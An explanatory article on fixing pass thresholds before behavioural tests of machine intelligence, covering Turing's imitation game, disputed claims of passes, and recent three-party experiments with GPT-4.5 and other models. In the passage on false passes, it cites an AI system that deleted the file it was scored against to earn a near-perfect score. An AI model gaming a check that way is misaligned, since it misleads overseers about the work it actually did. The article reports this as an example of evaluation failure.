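# Setting pass thresholds for behavioural tests of machine intelligence in advance

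## What a pass threshold consists of, and why it is fixed beforehand

A behavioural test of machine intelligence judges a machine only by its observable performance, such as the answers it gives, the moves it plays or the code it writes. The test's pass threshold is the full statement of what result counts as passing and under what conditions. Researchers, prize committees and gamblers have written such thresholds for conversation programs and other machines, and AI companies now write them to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

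In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He argued that settling the question by the ordinary meaning of its words would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and has to work out which is which. People who disagree about what thinking is can still agree on which one the interrogator identified as the machine.

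The rules of the game also determine what it measures. Turing had the participants communicate by typing so that looks and voice could not reveal which one was the machine. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, points out in an introduction to Turing's essay that Turing offered the game only as a "criterion" for thinking, and later said outright that he was not giving a definition. Unlike a definition, a criterion can be wrong about some cases.

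### The seven parts

Turing left parts of his game unspecified. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists among these gaps how long the game should last, how many times to play it before judging the machine, and how to score it. People have argued over them ever since. A complete threshold has seven parts, which the table illustrates with a driving test. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

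| Part | What it settles | In a driving test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the candidate has to do | A drive on public roads with a fixed list of manoeuvres |
| Judge | Who watches and scores | An examiner who has never taught the candidate |
| Comparison group | Which people the candidate must match or beat, if any | None |
| Test conditions | Time, place, equipment, permitted help, number of attempts | Forty minutes in daylight, no instructor in the car, one attempt a month |
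| Cut score | The number that separates pass from fail | At most ten minor faults |
| Decision rule | How the score, with its uncertainty, becomes a verdict | One drive decides; a dangerous fault fails the candidate whatever the count; a doubtful fault counts as a fault |
| Consequence | What follows from a pass or a fail | A full licence, or more lessons |

Suppose the examiner is told only to pass people who drive well, and a candidate commits eleven minor faults and brakes late once for a cyclist. Without a cut score, the examiner can decide that eleven faults is too many or that it is acceptable. The rain might excuse her, or the empty roads might count against her. The examiner can give extra weight to her excellent parking, or compare her with most eighteen-year-olds, who drive worse, or with taxi drivers, who drive better. The late braking might settle the matter, or it might be a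 lapse that a second drive would put right. If failing her seems harsh, the examiner can invent a licence for quiet roads only. Each of these readings is reasonable, so the examiner can reach the verdict they want without lying.

Leaving one part of the threshold open is enough to undermine it. If everything in the table is fixed except the number of attempts, a driver with a 20% chance of passing on any given day has about a 67% chance of holding a licence after five tries.

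Tests of AI models can have the same gap. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official deciding whether to allow the deployment of a model that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure from the inside. It suggests as a threshold that the model can write code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time. The example specifies a task, a cut score, experts who will read the results and a deployment decision that depends on them. It does not specify the number of runs, which the paper treats as outside the design of a single evaluation. With ten runs, one success would meet the threshold exactly, but a model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed at least once in ten runs about 40% of the time. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand whether one success in ten counts as reaching the threshold.

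### Why the line comes before the result

Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on a threshold while designing the test, so that they do not have to debate it once the results are in. They say a good threshold is convenient to measure, corresponds closely to the harm it stands for, and is easy to resolve, meaning that experts looking at the same results would agree on whether the model has crossed it. They offer this as practitioners' advice and leave experimental validation to later work, though the reasons for the advice also apply outside AI.

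Hindsight is one reason to fix the threshold beforehand. Once people know a result, they have trouble recalling what they would have said before it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) opens with a friend of the writer who claims that most people in 1995, shown today's systems, would have called their intelligence humanlike. He may well be right, but nobody can check, because most people in 1995 did not write down what would have convinced them.

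Judges may also have a stake in the answer. According to Scientific American, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gives Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's technology first in products until OpenAI says it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level ability across most fields. Because such a claim has financial consequences, the two companies' October 2025 agreement to have an independent expert panel verify it addresses the question of who judges. The rest of the threshold is still undefined. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a panel using that definition would still have to choose the tasks, the comparison group and the numerical cutoff.

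A stake need not be financial. In 1952, Turing described a version of his game in which each member of a jury questions one hidden player. He saw a risk that jurors who were afraid of being fooled would declare every player a machine "without proper consideration", as quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

The remaining reason applies only to machines. Once a machine can do a task, people tend to stop counting the task as a sign of intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. Chess is the usual example, and the engineer Claude Shannon (1950) anticipated the effect in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. He wrote that people generally supposed skilful chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or to "further restrict our concept" of it. Forty-seven years later, on 11 May 1997, IBM's computer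 Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match, the subject of *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007). Most people then restricted their concept of thinking, and chess, which had stood in for it, "suddenly became less important" in discussions of intelligence, as Scientific American puts it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people change their standards when they learn about advances in AI. Stanford's business school reports a study in which the researchers Monin and Santoro split around 800 people into two groups. One group read an article about the AI revolution and the other read one about trees. Both then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people see as beyond machines, such as personality, morality and relationships. Rating what makes someone human is not quite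 the same as judging whether a machine has passed a test. Still, if one article can change such ratings, a judge who has just watched a machine succeed is poorly placed to decide what the pass threshold should have been.

### Preregistration

Researchers can guard against this kind of drift through preregistration, which means depositing a dated plan in a registry before they collect any data. The plan states the hypothesis, the outcome that will decide it, the number of participants and the planned analysis. Readers can later compare the published paper with the plan.

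Suppose a drug does nothing, and a team measures twenty independent outcomes, each with a one-in-twenty chance of looking like a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 64%, so a team that can choose its main outcome afterwards will probably have a success to report. If the team preregisters its main outcome, it can still examine the other nineteen, but it must label what it finds there as exploration, which a new study must then confirm.

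Setting a pass threshold in advance serves the same purpose for a test of machine intelligence as registration does for a medical trial. The comparison is imperfect because a medical trial usually begins soon after it is registered, while decades may pass between setting a threshold and building a machine that can attempt the test. In that time, people learn more about the task.

### When moving the line is learning

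The serious objection to early thresholds is that whoever sets one first knows least about what it measures. Shannon's paper gives the example of Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. If you write the number of matches in each pile in binary and count the ones in each column, you can tell from the counts whether the player to move is in a losing position. By 1950 somebody had built a machine that played Nim perfectly this way. Anyone who had named perfect Nim as proof of thinking would have been right to withdraw the claim on learning of this method, because it shows that the game never required what they thought it did.

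Critics of Deep Blue said its win showed that chess, like Nim, could be won by brute calculation. They may have been right, but Shannon had described in 1950 how a computer could play chess by searching all variations to a fixed depth. Anyone who thought that search should not count could have said so in the 47 years before the win. Excluding search would also have meant giving up a purely behavioural test, because a rule about method concerns what happens inside the machine.

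The imitation game has drawn similar complaints. In 2014, reports claimed that a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, Eugene Goostman, had passed because 32% of judges took it for human in five-minute tests. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad replied, in the University of Southampton's *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, that fooling some share of judges for five minutes is the wrong thing to measure. He argued that to pass, a machine would have to converse in a way nobody could tell from a human pen-pal, for a lifetime if need be. His criticism of the five-minute test is convincing, but the test he proposes in its place could last a lifetime, so there would be no set point at which anyone could announce the result.

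In October 2025, researchers meeting in London to mark 75 years of Turing's paper agreed that his test had outlived its usefulness because people are too easily fooled, as Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports. Harnad had dismissed the fooling of judges eleven years earlier, over a much weaker program, so the objection was not made up to deny OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a pass. The timing still looks bad, because Scientific American counts GPT-4.5 as having decisively passed in 2025. A broader revision came in August 2026, when an article in *Science* proposed that evaluators stop asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human, as described in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, an AI centre at Cambridge.

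To tell whether a critic who changes the threshold has learned something or is evading the result, an onlooker can look at the history of the objection, as in Harnad's case, and at whether the critic would hold people to the new threshold. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that assessors should not demand more of machines than of humans, and many improvised requirements do demand more. Most of the other useful checks come from preregistration: recording the verdict under the old threshold, explaining what that threshold missed, and fixing the new one before testing the next machine.

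A more radical part of the argument that Daily Nous reports is that no single test is definitive and that evidence of intelligence accumulates, as it does when we judge other people. This seems right for forming an opinion, but it is less useful to someone who must pay out a prize or decide on a given day whether to release a model.

### Kinds of standard, kinds of error

A pass threshold can be relative or absolute. A relative standard requires the machine to do as well as some group of people. Examples are Turing's threshold and "high-school level", which is one of the forms of threshold that Gekker and colleagues allow. An absolute standard requires a fixed level of performance, however well anyone else does, such as perfect play at Nim or a threshold of ten faults on a driving test. A relative standard shifts when the people in the comparison group change, for instance when they get better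 tools. An absolute standard avoids this problem, but someone has to justify the level chosen.

People can confuse an absolute standard with a human one. In the nineteenth century, Maelzel's Chess Automaton toured as a chess-playing machine, and Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay to show that it was a fraud. As Shannon retells it, Poe argued that a true machine would always win, so the Automaton, which sometimes lost, must have a human at the controls. A chess master was indeed hidden inside, but Shannon calls the inference a non sequitur. Poe had held machines to an absolute standard of perfection that no human player meets.

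The Automaton is also an early example of a false pass, in which a system passes a test without having the ability in question. It fooled people because the test conditions did not rule out a man hidden in the box. Software can also pass falsely. Gekker and colleagues cite an AI system that was scored on whether its output matched the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, output an empty string, and got a nearly perfect score.

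A false fail occurs when a system that has the ability fails the test. Turing admitted that his game could produce false fails. Slow arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, and a machine might likewise think, but too differently from a man to imitate one. Scoring rules can also cause false fails, as when a model carries out 90% of a long procedure correctly, makes a mistake at the last step and receives zero.

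Which error matters more depends on what the test is for. Turing wanted to show that a machine can think, and for that purpose false fails are tolerable. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* states the usual view that a pass is good evidence of intelligence but a fail is not good evidence against it. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release often needs to show that it lacks a capability, and so must rely on fails, the weaker evidence. Breaking into one realistic test network shows that a model can do it, whereas a hundred failures show only that it did not succeed on those tasks with those tools and instructions. Gekker and colleagues ask how many sufficiently similar challenges a model would have to fail before evaluators could conclude, with high probability, that it cannot find other weaknesses of the same kind, but they give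 no number. They warn that missing a capability can lead to a release with serious risks, and that too strict a test holds back useful models and erodes the trust evaluators will need when a real danger appears.

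## What score counts as passing the imitation game

Turing's 1950 paper gives a non-numerical criterion for the imitation game. Some pages later, it forecasts how well computers would play the game by about 2000, and people looking for a pass threshold have often used the number in that forecast. Experimenters have since used other numbers too, so whether a machine passes can depend on which threshold is used.

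### What Turing wrote

Turing first described the game with three human players. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator has to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) treats this question as the pass threshold, with good reason, since Turing offered it as the replacement for "Can machines think?".

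The criterion is therefore a relative standard. Its cut score comes from the games between men and women, so nobody knows it until those games have been played. If interrogators are wrong in 40% of those games, they must also be wrong in 40% of the machine's games for it to pass. If men are poor at passing for women, and interrogators are wrong in only 10% of those games, the machine needs them to be wrong in only 10% of its own.

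Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning, and so would be wrong at least 30% of the time. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that Turing gave these figures as a prediction, not as a criterion for passing. A machine that fooled interrogators 30% of the time would therefore not pass on that basis alone.

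Turing described a jury version of his game in a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing wanted jurors who were not experts on machines. He said the machine would pass if a considerable share of them took it for a man, but he did not say how large that share had to be.

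Temtsin and colleagues report that Turing also guessed in 1952 that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to pass. In 1950 he had given machines about fifty years to reduce interrogators to 70% correct identifications. If that had been his pass mark, his estimate would have doubled in two years. He may have changed his mind, and the jury game is not quite the same game. But it is simpler to suppose that he saw a 30% error rate as a milestone some way short of a pass.

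### How the forecast became a pass mark

On 7 June 2014, the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London, where ten of the thirty interrogators (33%, though some reports gave 32%) took the chatbot Eugene Goostman for a human. The organisers announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. They counted a machine as passing if people mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute typed conversations.

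Kevin Warwick, who spoke for the organisers, argued that the event was stricter than earlier contests that had used Turing's name. It involved more side-by-side comparisons than any of them, independent observers checked it, and nobody fixed the questions or topics in advance. The free choice of topic is a merit, because a chatbot built for a known subject can rely on a small stock of answers. But these points concern the test conditions, and the dispute was about the score needed to pass.

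The computer scientist Stuart Shieber objected within days that Turing's sentence about 70% is a prediction of how machines will perform, not a pass mark. Harnad went further and rejected any such percentage as a pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues agree with Shieber, and add that the chatbot's persona, a 13-year-old Ukrainian, may have made interrogators more tolerant of clumsy English and limited knowledge.

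The organisers could have defended a smaller claim, that Turing's forecast had come true fourteen years late, but even that would have rested on very few conversations. A program that people mistake for a human a quarter of the time would still convince at least ten of thirty interrogators in about one contest in five. If one fewer interrogator had been convinced, the outcome would have depended on the wording of the rule, because a result of exactly 30% satisfies Turing's "no more than 70%" but fails the organisers' "more than 30%".

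### One result against several pass marks

Within a decade experimenters had large language models to test. These programs produce text after training on vast amounts of human writing, and they follow a prompt, which is a set of written instructions given before the conversation. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier two-party experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which each interrogator questioned a single hidden witness. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4, using the best of the prompts, to be human in 49.7% of games, and judged real humans to be human in 66%.

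| Pass mark | Share of games in which interrogators must take the machine for a human | GPT-4 at 49.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast, used as a pass mark | 30% | Passes by 19.7 points |
| Chance | 50% | Fails by 0.3 points |
| Human baseline | 66% | Fails by 16.3 points |

GPT-4 fell 0.3 points short of the 50% line, a shortfall that a few more lucky games would erase, but that line is a poor threshold for a two-party game anyway. An interrogator who tosses a coin will call half of all witnesses human, and one who trusts everyone will call all of them human, so a machine would score 50% with the first and 100% with the second, even though neither can tell people from machines. The human baseline is the right threshold for this experiment because the gap between the machine's score and the humans' score shows whether interrogators can tell the difference. GPT-4 scored 16 points below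 the humans, which means that interrogators could tell some of the time, so it failed.

Even the human baseline differs from Turing's, because the humans behind the 66% were being themselves, while the man in Turing's game pretends to be someone else. Wellyanto and colleagues ran a game that did include an impostor. They built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had the author's friends and colleagues question it alongside another friend who was pretending to be the author. The interrogators picked the system as the real author in 7 of 10 rounds, but ten rounds are too few to rule out luck.

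A three-party game avoids the problem with a 50% threshold. The interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human and must choose which, so the machine wins only when the human witness loses. A score of 50% is therefore both what random guessing would produce and what a human would get against an equally convincing human.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party games

The claim that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test is based on three-party games of this kind. Jones and Bergen published the experiments as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* in the journal PNAS in May 2026, after a preprint in March 2025. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran the study first with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then again with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

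Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator saw a split screen with a human in one half and a machine in the other, and could send one message at a time to each. After five minutes at most, the interrogator said which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

Some of the models played with a persona and some without. Both kinds of prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and both supplied facts that a human witness would know, such as recent news and, for the student games, the psychology courses on offer that term. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this prompt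 and the two strongest models from an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, was not significantly below 50%. A shortfall is significant when luck alone would rarely produce one so large. A weakness of this rule is that bored interrogators who click at random will give any machine a win rate of about 50%. To check for this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules and would also have scored about 50% if interrogators had been clicking at random.

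| Machine witness | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (from Meta) with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

ELIZA's score of 23% shows that most interrogators were paying attention. The score is still high for such a crude program, partly because some people chose ELIZA as the human when it did not behave as they expected an AI to, including one who thought an AI would not be so rude. Careless clicking cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73%, since random answers pull every score towards 50%.

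With the persona, both models passed in both groups. Without it, they scored 42% and 47% with Prolific participants. These scores were not significantly below half, so the models passed under the decision rule, but they clearly failed with the undergraduates. A rule of this form is easier to pass in a small study, because a real shortfall is less likely to be statistically significant.

Jones and Bergen do not think that the need for a persona undermines the result. They argue that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This is fair, but it means that the system that passed was GPT-4.5 together with a prompt that two researchers had selected for the purpose. The 36% figure shows how GPT-4.5 does when told only to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than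 Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models have the ability to appear human, but perhaps less ability to work out what that would take.

A machine might also score too high. Interrogators who are wrong 73% of the time, as they were with GPT-4.5, have noticed some difference between the witnesses but attached the labels the wrong way round. Reversing their answers would make them right 73% of the time. If passing means that nobody can tell the witnesses apart, GPT-4.5 did worse than LLaMa, which scored 56%. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem in a chat, so some real people would also beat most of the others. Turing's wording supports their reply, because it requires the machine to make the interrogator wrong as often as the man does, and it would be odd to fail a machine for doing so more often.

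Jones and Bergen preregistered a further study with fifteen-minute games, because five minutes is short when split between two conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. In 396 games with 205 Prolific participants, GPT-5 won 59.3%, LLaMa 55.6% and ELIZA 16.8%. Both language models passed again. The difference between GPT-5's score and 50% was only marginally significant, so the evidence that a machine can seem more human than people is weaker here than in the five-minute games.

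### A failure in New Zealand

Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in an experiment at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, first reported in 2025. They object that all earlier experimenters departed from Turing's instructions, above all by limiting the time. Jones and Bergen say that Turing suggested five minutes, but Temtsin and colleagues say that he set no duration. The disagreement goes back to Turing's forecast, which is the source of the five-minute figure.

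The Canterbury interrogators could take as long as they liked, and the pass threshold came from real games in which a man imitated a woman. After exclusions, there were 37 of these games and 37 with a computer, and each of the 185 participants played once. Everyone came in person, practised with the chat software first, and sat at a desk in one of two rooms. The researchers turned away people from computer science and philosophy because Turing had not wanted experts on his jury. The interrogators gave their verdict by putting a sticky note marked "HUMAN" on one laptop and one marked "COMPUTER" on the other.

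In the man-imitates-woman games, interrogators identified the players correctly in 16 of 37, or 43%. By Turing's criterion, then, a machine facing these people would have had to make them wrong 57% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo, the model on trial, did so once in 37 games. (One sentence in the paper attaches the two results to the wrong games, but the abstract and the statistical tables leave no doubt about which is which.)

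This is a rare measurement of the number that Turing did not specify, and it came out close to chance. The men were about as convincing as the women, and with 37 games the 43% is statistically compatible with 50%. Temtsin and colleagues say this evidence does not let them recommend one benchmark over the other, though they prefer the man-imitates-woman games as closer to Turing's idea. The result does not support a 30% threshold, but it helps experimenters with little money, because a 50% threshold is a tolerable substitute for a comparison that takes a great deal of work.

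### A pass in Finland

A later experiment in Finland suggests that unlimited time is not what exposes a machine. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran three-party games in Finnish in May 2026 with no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They predicted in their preregistration that the machine, ChatGPT 5.2, would fail. Models have seen far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

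The 36 participants took part online, each acting as an interrogator in one game while being a witness in another. An interrogator typed a question, saw the human's and the machine's answers appear together, and made a provisional choice. After at least three questions, the interrogator gave a final verdict. Segersven and Henttonen scored the verdicts by subtracting the number of wrong verdicts from the number of right ones and dividing by the total, counting the least confident verdicts as undecided. A score of 1 means every interrogator was right, and 0 means they did no better than chance.

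Interrogators were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, for a score of 0.03. The machine would fail only if the score differed significantly from zero, so it passed. This rule was lenient with so few games, because the machine would still have passed if interrogators had been right 22 times and wrong 14 times. The actual result, however, was almost exactly even.

The Finnish researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt that would help a language model pass, whereas Jones and Bergen wrote the persona themselves. The model produced a character between 18 and 35, a student or someone in work, who types quickly on a phone. Its instructions included writing incomplete sentences, forgetting details, dodging some questions, and avoiding lists and constant friendly agreement. Bergen had doubted that models could work out for themselves how to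 seem human, but by 2026 this one apparently could.

The researchers added one instruction of their own, to make each answer about as long as the human's answer to the same question. This removed a clue that might have exposed the machine, and Segersven and Henttonen accept that it may have helped. They did not run games without the instruction, so nobody knows whether it did, or by how much.

The interrogators also helped the machine by relying on misleading clues. Sixteen of them said they had recognised the human by colloquial Finnish. They used this clue in 23 of the 178 question rounds, choosing the right witness twice and the wrong one 15 times, and were undecided in the other 6. In one game, the interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The person recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator chose the machine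 as the human because its advice, though vaguer, was in slang and missing a comma.

### Why the verdicts differ

| | Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | Temtsin and colleagues | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4-Turbo | ChatGPT 5.2 |
| Persona | Chosen by researchers after trials | The same | Written by researchers | Written by the model |
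| Time | Up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes | No limit; 14 minutes on average | No limit; 30 to 100 minutes |
| Games with this machine | 254 | 150 | 37 | 36 |
| Interrogator right | 27% | 41% | 97% | 47%, with 8% undecided |
| Pass mark | Chance | Chance | Man-imitates-woman games | Chance |
| Verdict | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The different pass marks do not explain the split. GPT-4-Turbo convinced one interrogator in 37, so it fails at 30%, at 50% and at Canterbury's 57%, while GPT-4.5 with its persona passes at all three. The choice of mark does matter for results in between, such as LLaMa's 55.6% in the fifteen-minute games, which is above chance but just below 57%. However, the 57% mark was measured on New Zealanders in a laboratory and should not be applied strictly to Americans online.

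Temtsin and colleagues favour extra time as the explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. The cleanest comparison is LLaMa, which played with the persona against Prolific participants in both five-minute and fifteen-minute games. Its win rate was 65% in the shorter games and 56% in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Each drop could be chance, but both are in the same direction, so extra time probably helps interrogators a little. It would have to help them enormously to raise the share of right answers from 27% to 97%. The Finnish games were longer than the Canterbury ones, and the machine still passed. Within the Canterbury data, the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator got it right, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people stopped when they felt sure and a single mistake in the computer games left hardly any variation to explain.

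The machines themselves may be a better explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was the oldest language model in the table. Temtsin and colleagues describe another small three-party experiment with a model of that generation, in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. But Jones and Bergen report that in two-party games people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. Evidently, models of that age were often taken for humans when the interrogator had only a mental picture of a human to compare them with, but did badly next to a real one. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may generalise to other language models and expect that a repeat won't be worthwhile for several more generations, but the Finnish pass makes that look mistaken.

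The prompts also differed, in ways that probably made GPT-4-Turbo easier to spot. It had instructions to pose as a student at the university, use formal language and make frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd mixture. Its prompt contained no news and nothing about the campus, although its questioners came from there. The prompt also included an instruction to wait before answering, as a person would. A language model cannot do that by itself, so unless the chat software added a pause, the speed of the replies may have revealed that it was a machine. Jones and Bergen had their software delay each message according to its length.

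Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean bringing out a model's best performance. Jones and Bergen did more of this than the Canterbury team, which prepared by screening several chatbots with two questions and a conversation of ten exchanges. Researchers who want to show that some machine can pass may legitimately look for the best model and prompt. Showing that machines cannot pass requires the same search, and the machines must still fail. The Canterbury experiment did not search thoroughly enough to show this.

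A persona can also lower interrogators' expectations. Temtsin and colleagues compare Eugene Goostman with the prompt from an earlier GPT-4 experiment, which described a young, sassy character who does not know much and is bad at maths. Both characters make ignorance look natural. Jones and Bergen answer that such tricks cannot fully explain success in a three-party game, where the machine has to seem more human than a real person answering at the same time. They concede that the human participants might have matched GPT-4.5 if they, too, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

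A machine's score also depends on who the interrogators are. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, every machine scored 6 to 21 percentage points lower with undergraduates than with Prolific participants. Students questioning other students could ask about campus slang or where to have lunch, while a stranger on Prolific had no such common ground with the witness. The Canterbury interrogators had the same advantage as the students, and they had come to a laboratory to play one game after a practice session. They mistook GPT-4-Turbo for a human 3% of the time, while Jones and Bergen's interrogators mistook ELIZA for one 23% of the time. Since GPT-4-Turbo is far more capable than ELIZA, the Canterbury interrogators were probably trying harder.

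Interrogators' accuracy also depends on what they ask. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games and questions of knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, but few people did either. Participants who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than others. However, none of these studies recruited people who detect machines for a living, and none paid interrogators for being right.

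The language of the game mattered less than Segersven and Henttonen had expected, at least for Finnish. The subject of conversation may matter more. In an earlier game that Segersven ran with another colleague among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts of the sport right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

The interrogator can be software instead of a person. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) reports 72,191 Turing-like tests on six tasks, including conversation, captioning images and estimating colours. The tests used material from 636 people and 37 AI systems, judged by 1,916 people and 10 AI systems. The AI systems came close to passing for human with the human judges, but even simple AI judges were better than people at telling the two apart. A machine that scores 50% with human interrogators may therefore score much lower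 with software judges. Turing asked for jurors with no expertise in machines, which seems to exclude such software from his version. A company that wants to filter bots out of its website has no reason to exclude software judges, and would need a different pass threshold from Turing's.

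## What passing a behavioural test does and does not show

Philosophers argued about what a pass in the imitation game would prove for decades before any machine managed one. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, reduces the case for the test to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a machine passes the test, it gives sensible replies to what the interrogator types.
2. If a machine gives sensible replies to what an interrogator types, it is intelligent.
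3. Therefore, a machine that passes the test is intelligent.

"Intelligent" here means able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than somebody else. The second premise needs revising, because a machine that pressed keys at random could, by astonishing luck, type an hour of sensible replies. Defenders of the test can say instead that an intelligent machine is one with the capacity to reply sensibly to anything an interrogator might type, including questions nobody asked.

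### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that even this capacity is not enough. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which the second speaker's half makes sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write down what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block's argument is then:

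1. This machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything an interrogator can type in an hour.
2. The machine has no intelligence, because its programmers thought of every reply.
3. Therefore, the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and it matters how a machine produces its replies.

Block supports the second premise with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so they are really playing each other. His brilliant games are therefore no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

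The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The programmers can save space by writing only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, but on Block's figures each further question still makes the table 10¹⁵ times larger.

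| Questions from the interrogator | Length of conversation | Replies the table must hold for the last question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 minute | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | About 5 minutes | 10⁶⁰ |
| 8 | About 10 minutes | 10¹²⁰ |
| 25 | 30 minutes | 10³⁷⁵ |
| 50 | 1 hour | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, makes a less generous estimate. He lets the interrogator type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly from the 10,000 commonest words, and finds about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible opening messages. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, the Planck length being roughly the smallest distance that means anything in physics. The replies to the opening message alone would therefore not fit in it. Fifty exchanges would take the total past 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which is lower than his own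 figures imply.)

He also notices that the table would have to store the timing of each reply, because the interrogator would become suspicious if Aunt Bertha took as long to add 347 and 702 as to divide 40,803 by 203. The trick works only if the test has a fixed time limit and the judges cannot compare their conversations, since comparing them might reveal that the same table produced all the replies.

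Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. The claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly is a claim about a concept, so an imaginary counterexample can refute it. He is right about this, but Turing did not offer a definition. McDermott quotes Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing needed his criterion to hold only in the actual world. A machine too big to exist in the actual world is therefore not a counterexample to it.

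### Shieber's reply from physics

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and replies that a short series of ordinary tests would rule it out with near certainty:

1. If a machine replies sensibly in most of a large random sample of conversations, it would almost certainly do so in a large share of all possible conversations of that length.
2. To do this from stored replies, in conversations of more than about a minute, a machine would need more storage than the universe can provide.
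3. Therefore, a machine that does well in a large enough sample is almost certainly not relying on stored replies.

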